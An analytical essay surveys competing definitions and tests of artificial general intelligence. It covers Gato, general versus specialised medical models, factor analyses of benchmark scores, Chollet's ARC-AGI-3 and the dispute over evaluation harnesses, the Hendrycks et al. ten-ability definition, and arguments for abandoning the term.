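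Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. In humans, then, language is separate from reasoning, which can survive without it. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models. The contrast shows that mastering language is not the only way to acquire reasoning abilities, but it doesn't show that this approach fails for machines.

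A more serious difficulty is that training on one task may not produce one method. Internet text includes recipes, court judgments and chess games. A model needs a fact about Africa to predict the word after "The capital of Chad is" and multiplication to continue "17 × 24 =", and learning one helps little with the other. A network trained to predict all of this text might succeed by developing one broadly useful way of reasoning, or by developing thousands of narrow skills that share a few components.

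Agüera y Arcas's claims about what language models can do are therefore better supported than those about how they do it. Testing for transfer, meaning whether a model's skills support one another, requires experiments that change what the model learns.

### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, an early experiment of this kind. Gato was a single neural network with 1.18 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Soon afterwards, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, claimed that such systems needed only greater scale to reach AGI, according to O'Reilly.

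Gato's developers scored it on 604 simulated control tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0% and an expert system trained on the same task scores 100%. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of them. On 23 Atari games it did at least as well as the average person. A version trained only on Atari games beat human scores on 44 games.

On the robot, the single network stacked blocks whose shapes were missing from its training data about as well as a system built only for stacking. Its success rates for three of the five groups of shapes were 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5%, compared with 23%, 39.3% and 66% for the stacking system.

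Gato learned most of its control skills from specialist systems. Its developers first trained separate systems on the various games and simulated robots, recorded what those systems did, and trained Gato to imitate the recordings. Gato thus combined a large collection of narrow skills in one network, but it mostly performed a little worse than the specialists it copied.

To test transfer, the developers withheld four tasks from training, then gave a smaller network, with 364 million parameters, a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared versions previously trained on all the remaining data, only data from the same family of tasks, or only text and images, along with a version that had no previous training.

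| Withheld task | What earlier training contributed |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart | Training on everything was best; text and images alone did not help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot | Training on everything was best; text and images alone made results worse |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | Training on the same family of tasks was already enough; text and images alone helped |
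| The Atari game *Boxing* | No version benefited, and the one with no earlier training seemed to do best |

Transfer appeared where the new task resembled something in the training data. The developers suggest that picture captions helped with the apple task because the simulated world looks fairly natural, and that *Boxing* looked too different from anything in the training data to benefit. These results count against the idea that skills automatically support one another when they are combined in one network.

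Gato's results are much weaker evidence about today's systems. Gato was tiny by current standards and could consider only 1,024 tokens at once, too few to fit an informative demonstration of a new task. Its developers therefore had to retrain it for each new task, whereas a modern language model can often pick up a task from instructions or a few examples.

### General and specialised models in medicine

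Medicine has better recent evidence because developers have given several general models extra medical training and released both versions. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models that interpret images on 12 datasets from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology. They paired general and medical models from the same family and of similar size, such as Google's Gemma 3 and its medical counterpart, MedGemma.

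As released, the medical models did better than the general models on some datasets, most clearly for familiar kinds of image such as X-rays and CT scans. But this advantage was inconsistent, and a little adaptation of the general models removed most of it. For diagnosis, the adaptation was to train a small classifier on the general model's output, leaving the model itself unchanged. General models adapted this way often matched or beat the best unadapted medical models.

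Zhong and colleagues also adapted both kinds of model to images that were rare or absent in the medical models' training, such as laser scans of the retina. The general models often did as well as the medical ones or better, as one would expect if specialisation improves performance in some areas but weakens transfer to others. However, the developers of general models disclose only part of their training data, so some of these images may have been familiar to the general models.

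Results on text are also mixed. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) gave models full biomedical articles and multiple-choice questions that required critical reasoning. The medical models scored about the same as the general models they came from, and some scored lower. The difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

On the tasks in *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but trailed the leading ones on open-ended work. It scored 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, while the leading general models reached about 96%.

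Doctors' tools can still benefit from specialisation. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among people who already used OpenEvidence, it did better than all three on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, completeness and verifiability. These users may have preferred a familiar style, but OpenEvidence also led on all five measures in another breakdown of the results. Its highest rating in both analyses was for source quality, which depends on how a tool finds and cites research as well as on the model inside it. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vishwanath and colleagues in which the best general language models outperformed specialised clinical tools.

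These medical systems are all less narrow than Deep Blue was. MedGemma began as a general model and kept much of what it had learned, so the comparisons measure the effect of additional training in one field. They suggest that such training helps mainly on the tasks it targets, and that breadth is more useful when the images are unfamiliar or the questions open-ended. A hospital that needs one well-defined classification task done might sensibly buy the specialized model, even though the general model would work better with images from a new scanner.

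### One factor behind many scores

Another approach is to look for signs of general ability in the pattern of test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single factor, *g*, for general intelligence. They identify it using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the differences in people's scores.

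*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) applied the method to 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. One factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, though the correlation with size was moderate (0.49).

In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and found instead that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) explained the scores better than a single factor did. The number of factors can depend on which tests and models researchers include, so neither result establishes how many abilities language models have.

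A common factor does not prove that the systems use a common method. Suppose 100 companies each build ten completely separate narrow programs, one for each of ten tests, and that richer companies build better programs of every kind. If the scores on any two tests then have a correlation of 0.8, the share of the variation that one factor captures is

(1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 82%

This figure is nearly as high as Ilić's 85%, even though no program has learned anything from another. The factor here measures the companies' budgets. MIRI's imaginary "Kludge AI" illustrates the same point, with hardware in place of money.

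Scores can even be correlated without any single cause such as money. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that if each test draws on many small, independent abilities, and different tests share some of them, the scores will look as though one general ability produced them all.

The method also cannot detect an ability that every system lacks. If all 1,232 models scored zero at learning a new job over several days, their scores would not vary, so the test would contribute nothing to the factor. A model could therefore have a very high *g* relative to other models and still lack an ability that any competent employee has.

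Common factors are still useful for prediction. If a model does well on nine of the ten tests, it will probably do well on the tenth. But this prediction relies on future models resembling past ones. A program built to excel at a single test would break the pattern.

### Measuring generality apart from capability

Factor analysis requires a population of systems to compare. In *General Intelligence Disentangled via a Generality Metric for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia, and his colleagues presented a measure of generality that applies to a single system, regardless of what others can do.

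They start from the premise that nothing with limited resources can succeed at tasks of unlimited difficulty, so they treat a system as general if it succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. A specialised system succeeds at some very hard tasks and fails at some easy ones.

Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system passes. Its capability is the area under the curve of ψ, and its generality is the inverse of the spread:

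capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

The spread is zero if the system passes everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, and generality is then as high as it can be. To see how the measure treats ensembles, imagine tasks in ten fields, with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10 in each:

| System | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything up to difficulty 5 in all ten fields | 5 | 0 |
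| Passes everything in five fields and nothing in the others | 5 | 5 |
| One specialist that passes everything in one field | 1 | 3 |
| Ten such specialists with a perfect dispatcher | 10 | 0 |
| The same ten with a dispatcher that is right 90% of the time | 9 | 3 |

The first two systems have the same average performance, and only the spread shows that one is even and the other jagged. But the spread can mislead if it is read without the average. The single specialist passes only a tenth of all tasks and the collection with an imperfect dispatcher fails a random tenth, so both have a spread of 3.

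When Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues applied their measure to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that capability and generality can vary separately, so a very specialised system can still have high capability. The results depend on how testers define difficulty. Multiplying large numbers is much harder for a person than for a calculator, so a scale based on human difficulty may make a machine's performance look erratic when it would follow a smooth curve on another scale.

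In the table, ten specialists with a perfect dispatcher are as general as a system can be. If the tester added an eleventh field that no specialist covered, the collection's spread would rise from 0 to about 2.9. The tester can detect that gap only by including the missing field in the test, and builders who know about the field beforehand will add a specialist for it. A tester who wants to measure generality therefore has to keep some fields secret until the system is complete.

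## Definitions based on learning or cognitive profile, and proposals to drop the term

A task-parity definition does not require the ability to handle unfamiliar work, because a system that never learned anything new could still do every task on the list. Several other definitions require this ability or are based on the mental abilities behind it.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must do tasks immediately or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Those tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by doing important human work. Competing definitions differ from it on one or both criteria, and some critics would rather give up AGI as a goal.

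### Performance in every computable environment

The broadest definition dates from 2007 and comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. In words, "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their paper, "Universal Intelligence", expresses this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

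Here π is the agent, which chooses the actions. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one of them, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, and one that needs 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

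Legg and Hutter's formula and the parity share P are both weighted sums of performance. But Legg and Hutter weight by simplicity instead of wages, and they use no human baseline. Goldfeder and colleagues note that Legg and Hutter considered human intelligence "far too limited" to be the standard.

Nobody can compute Υ, because there are infinitely many environments and no general way to find K even for a single one. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require running every shorter one to rule it out. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. A tester can therefore find a short program for an environment but often can't know whether a shorter one exists. Υ can be approximated, though Legg and Hutter admitted that they would have to solve practical problems before turning it into a usable test.

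The weights also depend on the programming language. If a language makes the description of one environment 20 bits longer, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists universal intelligence among the proposals that treat a choice of values as purely technical. Giving the most weight to simple environments is a choice of values, as is weighting by wages.

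A collection of narrow systems could score well on this measure. The formula depends only on the agent's behaviour, so a hundred specialists and a dispatcher would get the same score as a single network that behaved identically. Although there are infinitely many environments, their weights add up to a finite total, so some finite set of environments must account for all but a millionth of that total. A collection that did as well as possible across that set, including working out which environment it was in, would come within about a millionth of the best achievable score. The formula allows such a collection, though nobody could build one because the set would be astronomically large.

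The same arithmetic weakens one of Goldfeder and colleagues' objections. They call the definition infeasible because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight, so a finite system can concentrate on those instead of spreading its energy evenly. Their definition still has the problem that nobody can calculate the score.

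### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring performance for a different reason. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying training data or building in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, largely reflected the intelligence of its engineers. Chollet instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how much new situations differed from earlier ones.

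In a much simplified form, his measure is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are built-in knowledge, and generalisation difficulty is higher when practice reveals less about the situations the system will face. Suppose two programs become equally good at an unfamiliar board game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 90 units of practice and the other needs 990. The programs would be equal under a task-parity definition, but the first is ten times as efficient because it used a total of 100 units of knowledge and practice, compared with 1,000 for the second.

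Chollet's full version measures knowledge and experience by the length of programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. He therefore built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle is different, which was supposed to make memorised answers useless.

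Developers may have found a way to train models for this skill too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes a method in which a developer has a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most of the real puzzles would resemble something the model had practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given only grids of numbers, referred to the right colours for them, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

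A fixed collection of narrow systems does badly under Chollet's definition, no matter how many jobs its members can do, because it never learns a new skill by itself. A collection that trains its own specialists could qualify, but only if it needed about as little data and built-in knowledge as a person does.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation's third test, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player needs to know little more than that objects persist, that they can contain other objects, and that some pursue goals.

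The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private. To check that two games were different, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being less than about half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games had too much in common. This check makes it hard to prepare one specialized system for several games at once.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so the figure doesn't mean that every person can solve every game.

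An AI's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

S = (h / a)²

where a is the AI's number of actions and h is the number taken by a typical person among those who finished the level. An AI that takes 20 actions when the person took 10 gets 25%. ARC Prize caps the ratio h/a at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matched the person on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%, whereas one that finished all five with twice as many actions would score only 25%.

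*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a November paper on the benchmark, points out that every exploratory move affects the score, while time spent reasoning and running other software does not. A system can therefore use a great deal of computation to save a few actions.

The first models tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at the launch, when the human standard was the second-best of ten players. The April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* gave a best score of 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

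#### Two harnesses

Astra's 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and where the model keeps only its own written notes between moves. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI had argued for such settings in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled it, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In one ARC game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, Sol solved all six with OpenAI's own harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's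 overall score with these settings as 38.3%, compared with 7.8% officially. (OpenAI's title mentions only a tripling, so the company presumably started from a higher figure of its own.)

Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, aren't allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. This fits his definition, since a setting that helps with any long task doesn't add skill specific to these games. The adapter arguably also gives a better comparison with people, who don't forget their unwritten thoughts after each move. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

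Comparing scores obtained with and without the adapter exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Astra's figure came from the adapter. Keeping earlier work mattered more on this test than thinking longer about each move. With the adapter and Astra's reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

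Harnesses built for particular games don't transfer to others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. The program resembles Block's lookup table and would be useless on a game for which it had no recorded moves.

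The foundation concluded from the Duke result that perceiving the grid was not what held the models back. The November paper, subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3", reaches the opposite conclusion. The Duke result doesn't settle this, because a strategy written by people who can see how a game works may reduce how much the model has to perceive for itself.

#### What the result says about efficiency

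With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a model works out the rules, it usually needs about as few moves as a person does. At least for these games, this contradicts ARC Prize's expectation that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

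Astra was much less efficient by other measures. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. It estimated that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Chollet's definition also includes priors, which the score leaves out. A person and a model that both need 30 actions get the same credit, even if the model has practised on a million similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Opus 5 had such practice, since Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse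 than the older model in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. One would expect these results if Anthropic had trained it on similar games, but they don't prove that it did. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI for another reason. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of the world. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and learning 55 games quickly is evidence about one kind of skill. It is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. The foundation stated this limitation before any model came close to a perfect score, which counts against any suspicion that the criteria for AGI were changed again in response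 to Astra's result.

An ensemble of narrow systems could pass ARC-AGI-3 if it could create the specialists it lacked. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game nobody had prepared it for, Astra wrote specialized programs, first to find routes, then to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. The reader of *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* counted this design, in which the system itself creates narrow processes when it needs them, as general.

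### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and more than thirty others published in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. It measures these abilities using a psychological theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, which draws on a century of test results to divide human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

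| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The framework specifies what to test without fixing a set of questions, so anyone can assess a new model with the best tests available at the time. But the project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026. GPT-5's score of 57% is more than a year old and shouldn't be used as an estimate of Astra's.

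The jagged profile across the ten abilities is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, which covers remembering a story after a delay or continuing to apply a correction from an earlier session. An employee who couldn't do this would need the same training every day. The definition scores abilities rather than performance in a job, so a model could improve a great deal at office work without raising its score.

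Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their standard is what one educated person can typically do, not the combined knowledge of surgeons, lawyers and engineers, and they don't offer the score as a forecast of automation. A system that scores 100% might therefore need further training to do most jobs, as most educated adults would. Conversely, a collection of narrow systems, each built for one job, could do most paid work but score poorly on memory or reasoning.

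#### Objections to adding the abilities up

The total is an ordinary average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that this lets points for speed make up for missing points for memory. GPT-5's average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores is zero.

The geometric mean is also flawed, because a single point can change it drastically. If GPT-5 had earned one point for storing memories, its ordinary average would have risen to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 49%. The result therefore depends heavily on how strictly the tester marks that point. Publishing all ten scores avoids having to choose a rule. The dispute is about how to describe systems that fall short, not about the definition itself, since every rule gives 100% to a system with full marks in everything.

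A more basic doubt is whether human abilities are the right categories for a machine. Psychologists derived these categories from how people's test scores vary together. A person with a good memory for stories may also remember other things well, but a program could have excellent recall of text and none of events. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this doubt by testing narrow abilities separately, and by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The second point is a reason to start with human categories, but it doesn't show that they cover everything a machine would need.

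An ensemble could earn many of these points. Suppose a developer connected GPT-5 to a speech system, a vision system and a fast program for simple operations, and each addition earned full marks in its own area. The total would rise from 57% to 74%, although no part had become more general. Some tests would be harder to pass this way. One requires the system to link what it sees with what it hears and recall one from the other, and another requires it to apply a person's preferences over time without a reminder. Parts that didn't share a memory would fail both. The definition therefore tests for some of the unity that best-of-many scoring ignores, but only in a few items.

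### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, but his earlier criterion puts more emphasis on how a system behaves when things go wrong. It requires flexibility along with human-level resourcefulness and reliability.

The shop's emissions report would have required resourcefulness, such as looking up the price of fuel to work out the litres when the accounts recorded only the cost. Reliability matters because a system with a good average score can still have rare but serious failures. A program that handles 99% of invoices correctly might beat the median bookkeeper on a test of fifty. At 10,000 invoices a month, it would make about 100 mistakes, and if they were unlike human mistakes, an auditor might not know where to look.

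In *A Definition of AGI*, the nearest equivalent is the precision of memory, which includes not making things up. This precision is only part of one ability, so an untrustworthy system could still score above 90%. It could not reach 100%, which may be why Marcus could accept both definitions.

A collection of narrow systems, one per job, would fail Marcus's criterion because it isn't flexible. Narrow systems could still help a general one meet the criterion, since they are often more reliable. Stockfish, for example, was more reliable at chess than early ChatGPT. A flexible model that reliably handed work to dependable narrow systems when appropriate might meet the criterion before any model did alone. The criterion's weakness is that it is hard to apply, because nobody has specified how to measure resourcefulness or how often a person of ordinary reliability fails.

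### Are people general?

All of these definitions except Legg and Hutter's use people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people overlook what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a computer and seems good only because other people are worse. People also can't navigate by echo as bats do.

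The chess example shows less than claimed, because Carlsen's losses to computers reflect a limit on how well people play, not on the range of things they can learn. Echolocation is the better example because it is an ability people mostly lack, though they have built sonar to do the job.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had answered LeCun on this point in December 2025. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in all computable environments. He called brains "extremely general" and argued that a brain, like a Turing machine (an idealised theoretical computer), could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him.

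Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true in principle, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both standards are poor tests of generality. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because even a very simple computer can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too hard. A typical rule for turning 100 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer would take 2¹⁰⁰ bits (about 10³⁰) to write down, so no machine that anyone will build could handle most such rules either. If this makes people specialised, everything is specialised, and the word "specialised" no longer distinguishes a person from Deep Blue. A person can learn a far wider range of useful things in a reasonable time than Deep Blue can.

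#### Speed of adaptation as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues praise the human ability to adapt and propose making adaptation the goal, under the name Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but object to his calling such ability general and comparing machines with people.

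They reject other definitions for setting goals that are infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They say the definition in OpenAI's charter is impossible to assess because a tester would have to check performance on an ever-growing set of tasks. But SAI covers any task people can do, so a tester would face the same endless list and would also have to train the system on each task. Testing a random sample of tasks would help with both definitions equally.

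Whether a system adapts faster than a person can also depend on how speed is measured. Astra learned the ARC games in fewer actions than people, but at about 27 times the cost per game. SAI also depends on which tasks are useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave open. They mention economic value as one possibility, but using it would bring back the problem of choosing weights.

Their case for specialised systems is more persuasive. Training one network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. A program that only predicts protein shapes will probably do so better than one that must also fold laundry. They want developers to build the strongest specialists and combine them where necessary, so they expect SAI to be an ensemble. Like Chollet, they require the system to keep learning, so a fixed set of experts would not qualify. The evidence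 from medicine is a reason for some caution, since the general models there often adapted to unfamiliar images as well as the specialised ones did.

Goldfeder and colleagues describe a system that can quickly learn any useful task it encounters, which is close to what Adams and other AGI researchers meant by a general system in 2012. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that the disagreement is only about words, and they answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. That may be true, but then they are arguing for a different name and a higher standard more than for a different kind of machine.

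### Giving up the goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop treating AGI, under any definition, as their guiding aim. They describe six "traps" that they think the term makes worse. In their account, a shared word creates an illusion of agreement. Vague aims lead to bad experiments, in which almost any result can seem to support the researchers' claim. People present choices about values as technical ones. Money, fashion or luck decides which goals the field adopts. Developers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. The last, "Normalized Exclusion", concerns who is left out when the field sets its goals.

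Some of this closely fits the history of the term. OpenAI's charter and the reported $100 billion criterion used "AGI" for two quite different conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt whether the value of tests such as ARC justifies the race for high scores that these tests encourage. The many reports that compare 99.9% with 7.8% are a good example of that race going wrong.

It is harder to show that the term causes these problems. Researchers also chase high scores and leave hypotheses vague in areas of machine learning unrelated to AGI, as many of the paper's examples show, so dropping the term would not stop them. Chollet's work is also something of a counterexample, because his attempt to define general intelligence led to a test precise enough that a machine's results proved his foundation's expectation about efficiency wrong.

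Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing AGI with specific goals, a variety of approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and communities. A specific goal might be to halve the number of tumours a screening program misses, which a hospital could check. They warn against uniting behind one idea, citing the decades in which most of the field neglected neural networks. The same history can support keeping AGI as one goal among several, since the people who adopted the name around 2002 were also a small group whom colleagues tended to dismiss. If the field does want a single aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a worthy purpose, but it is at least as vague as AGI and gives an engineer less idea of what to build.

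#### Is it already here?

Some researchers want to abandon the goal, but others think the field has reached it. In early 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does. The article extended Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim to a much stronger generation of models.

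Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article as a sign of confusion about the term. They reply that language alone is not enough for intelligence and point to Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. That objection works only if a human-level mind must be able to control a body. Many definitions, including *A Definition of AGI*, leave physical skill out.

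The first ARC-AGI-3 results, published in March, are harder to reconcile with the *Nature* article. Models that supposedly had human-level intelligence scored 0.5% or less on games that members of the public could finish at the first attempt. A defender could answer that the harness was partly to blame, or that a person who is very bad at video games is still intelligent, and could add that Astra overcame the difficulty within six months. Even so, the models of early 2026 lacked the ability to find out by trial how an unfamiliar thing works, which people use constantly. This disqualifies them if "human-level" rules out gaps of that size. The ten-ability definition does rule them out, because it requires full marks for reasoning and memory as well as for knowledge.

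#### Vague or ambiguous?

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that such disputes don't make the term useless, because a concept can have a vague boundary and still be meaningful. Nobody can say exactly what height makes a person tall, but everyone can identify some people who are tall and some who aren't. Likewise, Deep Blue was clearly not general, while a machine that could learn any human job as quickly as a person clearly would be.

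This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can name the day on which AGI will arrive, but a weaker one to the complaint that people mean different things by the word. People who disagree about what height counts as tall still agree on who is taller, whereas different definitions of AGI can rank the same systems in different orders. A collection of specialist systems that did every existing job but learned nothing new would rank above a quick-learning system with no professional skills under OpenAI's charter, and below it under Chollet's definition. Moving the boundary would not reconcile the two definitions, because they measure different things.
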